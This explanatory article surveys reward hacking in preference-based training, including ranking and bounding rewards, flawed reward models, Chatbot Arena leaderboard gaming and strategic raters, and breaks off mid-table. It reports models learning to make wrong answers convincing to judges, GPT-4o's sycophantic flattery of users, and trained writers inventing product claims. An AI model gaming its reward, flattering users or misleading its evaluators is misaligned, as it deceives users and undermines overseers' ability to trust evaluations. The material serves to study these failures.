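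Standardising scores within a group already limits the effect of an exploit. In a group of m answers, no advantage can exceed √(m − 1), however high the raw score. This maximum is 1.73 for four answers and 3.87 for 16. If the scores are converted to ranks before standardising, the maximum falls to 1.34 for four answers and 1.63 for 16, so converting to ranks weakens a single exploit much more in large groups.

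Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores, which can be useful. Four jokes with scores of 9, 2, 1.9 and 1.8 get the same rank-based values as four with evenly spaced scores. If all four answers are exploits, one of them still gets the top value, because neither ranks nor standardised scores measure absolute quality.

Yao and colleagues tested GRPO with an extreme reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A larger model classed 48% to 53% of the resulting answers as reward hacking, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one answer in four contains the phrase, that answer's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 1.73 under GRPO. Yao and colleagues think GRPO's smaller advantage explains the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, since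 DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by the standard deviation, had a rate of 67% for the smallest model and 45.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

### A ceiling on the reward

Fu and colleagues propose *Preference As Reward* (PAR), which passes each score through an S-shaped curve:

reward = 1/(1 + e^−(r − r₀)).

Here r is the answer's score and r₀ is the score of a reference answer, written by the policy before this training. The result is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference one, so it can't exceed 1. If the reference answer scores 2, the four answers in the table get rewards of 1.00, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. As with ranks, the real jokes get different rewards, but the exploit still gets the highest reward.

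The ceiling matters most when good answers can get close to it. Suppose a good answer scores 5 points above the reference and an exploit scores 10 above it. Fu and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty (β) at 0.005. Under the formula for the best policy, raw scores would multiply the odds of the exploit against the good answer by e^1000. PAR gives the two answers rewards of 0.9933 and 0.99995, which multiplies those odds by less than 4. But if the best good answer scores only 1 point above the reference, PAR multiplies the odds by about e^54. In that case the ceiling offers little protection in the long run, although it still limits how strongly each training step pushes towards the exploit.

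The table compares several ways of adjusting the reward, using results after one pass of PPO with Gemma2-2B. DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained model's responses against the starting model's, and the win rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score cut off at one standard deviation from the running average | 0.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
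| Score rescaled linearly to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The cut-off probably failed because it followed the running average of the policy's scores, so the maximum reward rose as the scores did. The linear rescaling achieved most of PAR's improvement, which seems to come mostly from limiting the reward's range. The S-shape added about four points. PAR's advantage was clearer in longer training. It kept its high win rate over two passes through the data, while the linear rescaling and the averaged reward model did not keep theirs.

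Fu and colleagues noticed that several methods began to fail when the reward model's score passed about 6. The win rate implied by the reward model also matched the judge's up to about 80%, but then the judge's win rate dropped suddenly. PAR stopped the policy from going far beyond that point. A heavier KL penalty also helped, but produced a lower win rate than PAR at similar scores.

They found much less to fix in GRPO. Its win rate fell late in training, but the reward fell as well, so they did not count this as reward hacking. PAR did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO. GRPO did better here than in Yao and colleagues' test, where a single phrase could bring a much larger reward.

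### Rankings from language-model judges

Ranks are also useful when the judge is better at comparing answers than at scoring them. A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads two answers, often writes out its reasons, and picks the better one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RRC* that developers usually turn this choice into a score by taking the probability that the model picks a given answer. After the model has written out its reasons, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it hardly distinguishes a slightly better answer from a much better one.

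Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) instead counts how many comparisons each answer wins. In one version, the judge compares the answers in a group with one another. In the other, it compares each answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers from a reference policy, so the standard doesn't change as the policy improves. The judge can also repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with GRPO.

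| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one reference answer | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

The probability in the second row already lies between 0 and 1, so bounding can't explain the improvement in the rows below it. Part of that improvement might come from the judge comparing each answer with several others instead of one, and repeated votes helped further. These benchmarks measure the quality of ordinary answers, so the gains are little evidence that the reward is harder to exploit.

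A judge's comparisons may also contradict one another. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models compare every pair in groups of four answers. Between 5% and 9% of the groups contained a cycle. The researchers attribute these cycles mainly to random error, and remove the comparisons that are least consistent with the rest.

For example, suppose the correct order of five jokes is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it ranks E above B. Counting wins leaves B tied with C, and D tied with E. If the developer drops that one verdict and scores each joke by its wins minus its losses, A through E score 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which restores the correct order.

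A Qwen3-14B policy trained with this reward scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.0 for Elo ratings fitted to the same kind of judgements. Both figures have a margin of 1.1, so the difference could be chance. The method had the best score on five of seven measures. However, it can't remove an exploit that the judge consistently prefers to other responses, because those verdicts contain no cycles and fit a single order with the exploit at the top.

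Asking a language model to write out a whole ranking at once is less reliable. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used prompts that each call for a particular style, worded each prompt three ways without changing its meaning, and checked whether a model ranked the same four answers in the same order all three times.

| Model | Picked the best of four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
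| Qwen2.5-7B, writing a ranking | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, writing a ranking | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, writing a ranking | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scoring each answer | 49.2% | 58.0% |

Random orders would agree all three times in about 0.2% of cases. Qwen3-235B was as good as the scoring model at finding the best answer, but far less consistent about the full order. In a group of four, an answer that drops from second to last place loses 1.33 points of rank value, so a harmless change in the prompt could make training discourage an answer it would otherwise have encouraged. Much of this noise may cancel over many prompts, but it would slow training.

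### Gains from bounding and gains from ranking

The large gains against exploits come from bounding the reward. PAR uses the same reward model as ordinary PPO and, for a given prompt and reference answers, puts the answers in the same order, but the win rate rose from 0.1% with PPO to 70.8% with PAR. Converting scores to ranks also bounds them, so it should give some of the same protection. GRPO already provides part of that protection by standardising rewards, so a developer who uses it has less to gain from bounding rewards or converting them to ranks.

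Separately, ranking gives a better training signal among ordinary answers. The clearest example is RRC's gain of three to four points on AlpacaEval2 before repeated voting. Training the reward model on people's rankings is a different step, and it improves robustness mainly because raters see and compare more answers.

Neither change helps when the reward model puts a flawed answer above a sound one. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers, to measure how often this happens. Each pair contains a sound answer and one of similar length with a deliberate flaw, such as a made-up authority, a missing step in the reasoning or polished writing that hides a mistake. Lawyers helped write the legal and policy questions, and law students checked the pairs.

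Eight reward models gave the sound answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs on average. Size was a poor predictor of accuracy, since a 20-billion-parameter model scored 79.9% and one with 3 billion scored 82.8%. The averages also obscure severe weaknesses, such as one model that preferred the sound answer only 21.4% of the time when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. A policy trained against that model could raise its reward by sounding more certain, and bounding the reward or converting it to ranks would not reverse the preference.

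HARVE edits the reward model itself. It takes pairs of answers that the model misjudged and calculates the average difference between the network's internal vectors for the flawed and sound answers. It then changes the weights that turn these vectors into scores, so that the difference affects the score less. On the targeted kinds of flaw, this raised the average preference for the sound answer by 21.1 percentage points, without retraining the network. However, it made some models worse in other ways. For example, the model that had done so badly on caveats fell from 36% to 29% on hard mathematics comparisons. The method also needs examples of each flaw, so it can't correct an exploit that nobody has found yet.

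## Can a system exploit a reward based on popularity?

A developer could avoid reward-model errors by having people rank every answer and using each answer's rank as its reward. How easily a system can exploit this reward depends on its task. In *prediction*, the system estimates how people have ranked a fixed set of answers, and the right scoring rule makes honesty its best strategy. In *production*, the system writes the answers itself and gets a higher reward when people rank them higher. No known scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for production, because people can rank an answer highly for reasons other than its quality.

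### Rewarding honest predictions

Suppose people vote for the best of three rain jokes. The umbrella joke gets 50% of the votes, the Monday joke 30% and the cloud joke 20%. A system has to predict these shares without seeing them. Under the *logarithmic score*, each vote earns the system the natural logarithm of the share it predicted for the joke that the voter chose. If the true shares are p and the predicted shares are q, the average score per vote is

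Σ p ln q, summed over the jokes.

Predicting the true shares scores 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −1.03. An overconfident prediction of 80/10/10 scores 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.3 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.1 = −1.26. The last column of the table shows a simpler rule, which uses the predicted share instead of its logarithm.

| Prediction | Logarithmic score | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 (the true shares) | −1.03 | 0.38 |
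| Equal shares | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| 80/10/10 | −1.26 | 0.45 |
| 100/0/0 | Minus infinity | 0.50 |

Under the logarithmic score, no prediction scores higher than the true shares. If the true shares are p and the predicted shares are q, the prediction falls short by Σ p ln(p/q), the KL divergence, which is never negative. (Since ln t ≤ t − 1, Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0.) Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. The simpler rule is improper, because the system earns the most reward by predicting that the favourite gets the entire share.

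In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used an improper rule to pay people for judging computer programs. People who claimed to be certain earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. Someone who is 60% sure therefore expects $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. The researchers meant the scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidences as real probabilities.

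The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, applied to every pick in a ranking. Fitting a reward model is therefore a prediction task with a proper score, although the model can match the true probabilities only if the Plackett-Luce formula can represent them.

A proper score doesn't stop a system from cheating. If the system can see the votes, it can copy them without any ability to judge humour. Published polls pose a subtler problem because their results may be in the system's training data, so a high score may reflect memorised results. Developers can avoid both problems by testing the system on votes cast after its training data ends and denying it access to those votes.

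Predictions can also change the votes. Suppose the system publishes 80/10/10 and voters follow the favourite until the actual shares are 80/10/10. The prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.1 = −0.64, compared with −1.03 for an honest prediction of the original vote. So a system that can influence voters gets a higher reward by making the vote lopsided. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which about 14,000 people could download unknown songs. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs those would be. Keeping predictions secret until voting closes removes this incentive.

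### Teaching models what people prefer

Several recent projects train models to predict opinions, but most don't use a proper score. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models partly on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions whose correct answer depends on whose opinion the question is about. The models first learned to reason from the viewpoints of three contrasting roles, then trained with GRPO on a reward for correct answers and varied wording. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the survey questions rose from 33% to 49%.

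This reward encourages the model to name each group's most likely answer, but not to report how opinions within the group are split. The extra reward for variety measures variety in the text rather than in the opinions, so a model could raise it by using a larger vocabulary. It increased accuracy on the survey questions by about two points but lowered the score on a test of ethical judgement by nearly three.

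A reward model can learn something about divided opinion even when its training data contain only one vote per pair. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for ten verdicts on each training pair. The loss required an extra gap of 1 between the two scores if all ten verdicts agreed, 0.4 if they split seven to three, and 0 if they split evenly. For prompts with several valid answers, this raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimates of public preference from 0.57 to 0.63. For prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The test used only 150 pairs, and the estimates came from three annotators who guessed how ten people would vote, not from an actual vote.

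For jokes, a better source of real votes is *The New Yorker*'s contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon and a crowd rates each caption as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, reports that GPT-4 Turbo picked the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time in earlier work. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) found that telling a model to imagine various kinds of reader made no significant difference to such predictions, but training it on the crowd's rankings brought it level with human experts.

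The largest study of this kind is *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* by Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026). They collected 317 million judgements that people had already made in everyday activities, such as accepting a paper or upvoting a post. The collection includes 384,000 jokes with 76 million votes. They then compared three kinds of predictor: programs that check features of a text, written criteria that a language model applies, and a model trained directly on the texts and their votes. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. People's votes on jokes and stories evidently depend on things nobody has managed to write down, though a model can learn some of them.

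### From predicting votes to winning them

A model that predicts votes can also serve as a reward for a model that writes. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) suggested this for cartoon captions, with a model trained on the contest rankings as the reward in RLHF. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) describes a Llama 3 model, trained on caption rankings with DPO, that gives each new caption a reward score. Twenty people then rated captions for 20 cartoons. For short stories, *LitBench* (2025) tests how well language models predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit.

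Once a developer trains a writer against such a predictor, the proper score no longer protects the developer from gaming. The score rewarded the predictor for accurate predictions about a fixed set of jokes, but the writer's reward is the prediction, which it can raise by changing the joke.

Upvotes also make a weak reward because they depend on how many people saw something as well as how much people like it. Suppose a site shows the cloud joke to 10,000 people and 4% upvote it, and shows the umbrella joke to 1,000 people and 20% upvote it. The cloud joke gets 400 upvotes and the umbrella joke 200, although people who see the umbrella joke are five times as likely to upvote it. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model requires knowing which jokes each person saw, and an upvote count doesn't record that. Spangher and colleagues had to test their data for influences from outside the text, such as the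 time of day someone posted it.

Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a language model exploited a reward model built from upvotes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The language model's answers grew longer and their quality fell.

The developer in the opening example has no such predictor, since people rank every answer. The case for thinking that this reward is hard to exploit rests on three premises:

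1. There is no answer key to find. A system can cheat on an arithmetic test by getting hold of the answers, but no file contains the funniest joke about rain.
2. Many raters are harder to please by accident than one.
3. Rank is relative. An answer earns a high reward only by beating other answers, so a trick that every competitor copies stops paying.

### Learning the crowd's taste

The first premise is literally true, and Spangher and colleagues' results give it some support. A system can't succeed with a joke-writing checklist alone if the checklist misses part of what voters respond to. Community votes were the hardest kind of judgement to capture in criteria, and the criteria tended to miss more in fields with more judges (a correlation of 0.46).

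A system can exploit a reward based on popularity without written criteria, as long as it has enough votes to learn what the crowd tends to prefer. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models from these votes, and by 2025 AI companies were competing hard for the top places.

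Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained models on a fixed number of examples and varied the share that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on other tests improved little. Part of the gain may be legitimate, since a model trained on the questions people ask should get better at answering them. Still, a reader who saw only the ArenaHard result would think the models had improved much more broadly than they had.

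Companies also had very unequal opportunities to learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with both companies and had its own models on the site. They disclose this, and the training experiment doesn't depend on their affiliation.

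A developer might try to block exploits by adding written criteria to the reward, such as "no flattery" and "under 30 words". Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a preference model gave to written criteria, the more it lost of the preferences that the criteria didn't cover. Giving more weight to those other preferences didn't make the model lose the criteria. The loss is probably acceptable if it blocks some exploits, but a long list of rules could produce jokes that satisfy all of them and aren't funny.

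### More raters, same weaknesses

The second premise depends on why raters make mistakes, because adding raters cancels out the mistakes they make separately but reinforces those they share. Suppose a dull joke has a 30% chance of winning each rater's vote over a good one, because people get distracted or click the wrong button. If 25 people vote independently, the dull joke wins a majority less than 2% of the time. But suppose the dull joke opens with a compliment to the reader, which raises its chance with each rater to 60%. It then wins a majority 85% of the time with 25 voters, and 98% of the time with 101.

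People agree about taste more than one might expect, particularly when they compare things instead of rating them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Each expert rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orders), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities.

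The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons kept their advantage in a control experiment with equal numbers of judgements. So a developer who wants a stable measure of taste should probably ask for comparisons. A stable measure isn't necessarily safe to optimise, though, because these painters weren't adjusting their work to the experts' votes, and a shared taste is also easier for a system to learn.

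Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a system does adjust. They trained language models to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. One version of the question-answering model had a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, so it was directly rewarded for popularity. Another had a reward based on people's judgements of the same kind of argument. The programming reward simulated the simple checks people tend to run. The judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

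| Training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Simple program checks | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, people approved of more answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The trained models had become better at presenting wrong answers, for example by defending them more consistently. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and wrong ones misled people much less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training algorithm.

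A larger panel would have helped little. Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after training, depending on the task, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. If 25 judges voted independently at the rates in the first row of the table, a majority would approve about 37% of wrong answers before training and 98% afterwards. (The real change would be smaller, because some wrong answers convince nearly everyone and others nearly no one.)

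The experiment used small models that are now several years old, and tasks where voters can approve of incorrect answers, so it doesn't measure how often a joke wins votes without being funny. It does show that ordinary training on ordinary votes can teach a model to exploit the voters. A detection method that examines a model's internals had almost perfectly identified a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

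### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a popularity signal in a commercial product was *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

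The update made several changes, including adding a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and test results and launched it. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

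A bigger trial would probably have had the same result, because the users in the trial really preferred the new version. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People pressed the button moments after reading an answer, before they could know whether the advice was good.

The case is weaker evidence against rankings than it first appears. A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to others, and only some users press the button. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no test that isolates the effect of this feedback. Most importantly, although the feedback came from a great many people, each answer was usually judged only by the user it was written for, so flattering that one person was enough. If a hundred people rank the same four jokes, a compliment aimed at one person won't sway the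 other 99. Having many people rate each answer would therefore give some protection against personal flattery, though not against flattery that works on everybody.

### Competing for an audience

The third premise is that relative rewards discourage tricks, because a trick gives no advantage once everyone uses it. Suppose two companies' joke writers each win half the votes, and opening with a compliment raises a joke's chance of beating a plain one to 60%. The first company to add compliments gains ten percentage points. When the second follows, both return to 50%. But neither can drop the compliments without falling to 40%, so readers keep getting a compliment with every joke even though it no longer gives either company an advantage.

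El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this kind of pressure in sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A language model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. The first model then trained on the winning messages. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on them.

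The table shows results for the second version. The third column gives the trained writer's win rate against the untrained one. The last two columns show how often a separate model flagged messages for misrepresenting the product (sales) or containing disinformation (the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
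| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more votes while spreading less disinformation, so gaining votes doesn't always mean spreading more falsehoods. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 189% for Qwen on social media, but most of the messages were unobjectionable both before and after training. In their summary, they also pair figures from different models and training methods. For example, they list a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

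Simulated audience members all played by one model might share weaknesses that real people lack. El and Zou tested this only for Llama's sales pitches. Real people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated rate, so in that case the gain in appeal carried over to people. The experiment didn't include rival companies responding to each other over time, so the race to the bottom that El and Zou warn of is inferred from results for one writer at a time.

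The audience could not check the claims in any of these tasks. In one pitch, the trained writer claimed that a smartwatch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. An invented detail like this can make a pitch more attractive without any penalty to the writer. A writer can't cheat this way with a two-line joke about rain, because the joke makes no claims that anyone needs to check.

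Relative rank also has no fixed reference point, so all the competitors can get worse without any change in their rewards. Zhao and colleagues' work on paintings suggests a partial remedy. They ordered the paintings by comparisons, then tied that order to a 1-to-5 scale using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these anchors, two ways of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. A developer could likewise include a few old jokes of known quality in every ranking to reveal a general decline. However, the old jokes wouldn't reveal whether a compliment was helping new jokes beat them.

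### Publishing only the best score

A company can also climb a popularity ranking without improving its answers, by entering many times and publishing its best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and choose which one to make public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

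This works because scores based on a limited number of votes partly depend on luck. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four models from other developers scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

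If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, which fits those margins, the best score among 27 identical copies of a model would be about 20 points too high on average. That adds only three wins per hundred direct comparisons, but it could lift a model past several rivals. Choosing the best-scoring version raises the score more when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit, but their paper gives two conflicting figures for it (about 100 points from ten versions, and about 50 from twenty), so the live test is better evidence. They had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much Meta gained.

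In this example, all votes are honest and no model learns to flatter voters. The gain from luck disappears if the site discards the old votes and scores the chosen version on new ones. The remaining gain comes from choosing a version that voters do prefer, which may not be the better model. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three.

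Chance also affects which joke wins when a few people rank a policy's answers during training. Over many prompts this effect mostly averages out, unlike the raters' shared liking for compliments.

### When being liked is the goal

A comedian who studies what makes audiences laugh, and then writes more of it, isn't cheating. Similarly, if a policy learns from millions of votes that people enjoy a short set-up and a surprising last word, its jokes will get better as its reward rises. For a joke about rain, there may be no standard besides popularity, so it would be odd to call this exploitation.

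The reply fails when an answer makes claims that could be false. Sales pitches and answers to reading questions can be judged on accuracy as well as approval. Training on approval made the pitches misrepresent products slightly more often, and it made the reading answers more convincing but hardly more correct. In Wen and colleagues' reading test, the correct answers had themselves been settled by a kind of vote among three to five people with no time limit. Both these people and the judges whom the models misled were assessing correctness, but only the judges, who had three minutes, were easy to fool.

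That suggests a practical test for exploitation, even in matters of taste. Give the same people more time, or tell them something relevant that they didn't know, and see whether they still prefer the answer. A funny joke should pass, and so should a song or a colour scheme. A compliment that won the vote might not, once people learn that every reader gets the same one. The sycophantic GPT-4o did badly on roughly this test, which its users ran by accident over a weekend. (The test has limits of its own. Few jokes are funnier on the tenth reading, and a panel that thinks too hard about a pun will turn against it.)

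The defence doesn't cover advice, even when the advice contains no false statements. A user who asks whether to send an angry letter may like being told to send it, but a vote taken on the spot can't measure how things stand a week later, which is what matters to that user.

Even for jokes, votes on single answers don't capture an audience's desire for variety, because each rater judges a joke as if hearing it for the first time. Without a KL penalty, the policy that earns the most reward tells the same top-ranked joke every time anyone asks for one about rain. The joke would deserve its ranking, but people would soon tire of hearing it.

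## Can raters distort the ranking on purpose?

A rater who knows how a developer combines rankings can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose two people rank three jokes. Their honest rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C, and the developer uses the Borda count, which here gives a joke one point for each joke ranked below it. A and B tie with three points each, and C gets none. If the first rater keeps A first but swaps the other two, reporting A, C, B, then A keeps its three points, B drops to two, and A wins.

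Voting theorists call this *burying* a rival, and it also works on fitted scores. The Plackett-Luce model gives A and B equal worths when both rankings are honest, but gives A 2.8 times the worth of B when one ranking buries B. Splitting the rankings into pairs reduces the ratio only to 2.1.

Burying can backfire. If the second rater also lies and reports B, C, A, all three jokes get two points, and C could win a random tie-break although both raters like it least. Real voters still try it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research that documented such tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections.

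### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

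A developer therefore can't remove the incentive to lie just by replacing the Borda count with another rule for choosing a best answer, such as the Copeland rule. Every such rule except a dictatorship has some set of rankings in which a rater would gain by misreporting.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise, or whether raters would recognise them. A rater usually has to know roughly how the others will vote, and must care who wins. The theorem also has gaps that a developer can use:

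- With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting against your favourite can only hurt it. (This doesn't protect a reward model trained on pairs. It combines verdicts on many pairs, so a lie about B and C can still help A.)
- A rule may use chance. If the developer picks a rater at random and adopts her favourite, no rater has a reason to lie, but the result may please nobody else.
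- The theorem assumes that people might hold any ranking at all. Some questions limit the possibilities.

Suppose three raters want jokes of 10, 20 and 60 words, and each prefers lengths closer to her own ideal. If the developer averages their requests, the result is 30 words, and the third rater can get exactly what she wants by asking for 150. If the developer takes the median, the result is 20 words, and it stays at 20 even if the third rater asks for 150 or the first asks for one.

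### The cost of honesty in reward learning

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training on preferences. In its setting, k raters each compare n fixed pairs of answers. Each rater's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. A dishonest rater answers as if her weights were different.

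One of their examples, applied here to jokes, has two raters. The first rater cares only about puns and the second only about rhyme. Joke X has half a unit of each, while joke Y has three quarters of a unit of puns and no rhyme. X has the higher average reward (1/2 against 3/8), so X wins if both raters vote honestly. If the first rater pretends to dislike rhyme as much as she likes puns, X's apparent average falls to 1/4 and Y wins. Her actual reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second rater's falls from 1/2 to zero.

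Raters can also exaggerate their preferences. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater expresses it, so someone with a mild preference can make it look strong by choosing the same way every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one existing method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by claiming a very strong preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

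Guaranteeing honesty can also lower the average reward. They prove that, with k raters, a strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. For example, suppose ten raters each love a different joke and all of them like an eleventh joke nearly as much. Telling the eleventh joke gives an average reward of almost 1. A dictatorship, which follows one rater's preferences, tells her favourite joke, which is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine, for an average of 1/10. A dictator with ordinary tastes would often do much better.

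Their proposed compromise, the *pessimistic median*, is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters.
3. Score each policy using the least favourable medians within the margins of error, and choose the policy with the best score.

With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons per rater halves it. If all k raters are honest, the policy falls short of the best average reward by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term, but keeping the second from quadrupling requires 16 times as many comparisons per rater.

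The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding puns without changing the amount of rhyme. The best policy then sets every feature to its maximum or minimum. With an odd number of raters, the median weight on puns is positive exactly when most raters like puns, so the method is equivalent to a separate majority vote on each feature, between its maximum and minimum. The independence assumption fails for jokes X and Y, because choosing more puns means giving up rhyme.

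The guarantees also require each rater's comparisons to cover the features well, and the median weights to be close to the average weights. The two can be far apart when a minority feels strongly. If 51% of raters slightly dislike puns and 49% love them, the median rule penalizes puns even though the average weight favors them.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards give some voters a much stronger motive to lie than hired raters have, because a high place on Chatbot Arena brings an AI company publicity and customers. Three studies simulated dishonest voting using the site's past data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) each used about 1.7 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000.

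| Study | Dishonest votes | Effect on the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 322 | 5th to 4th place |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,127 | 5th to 1st place |
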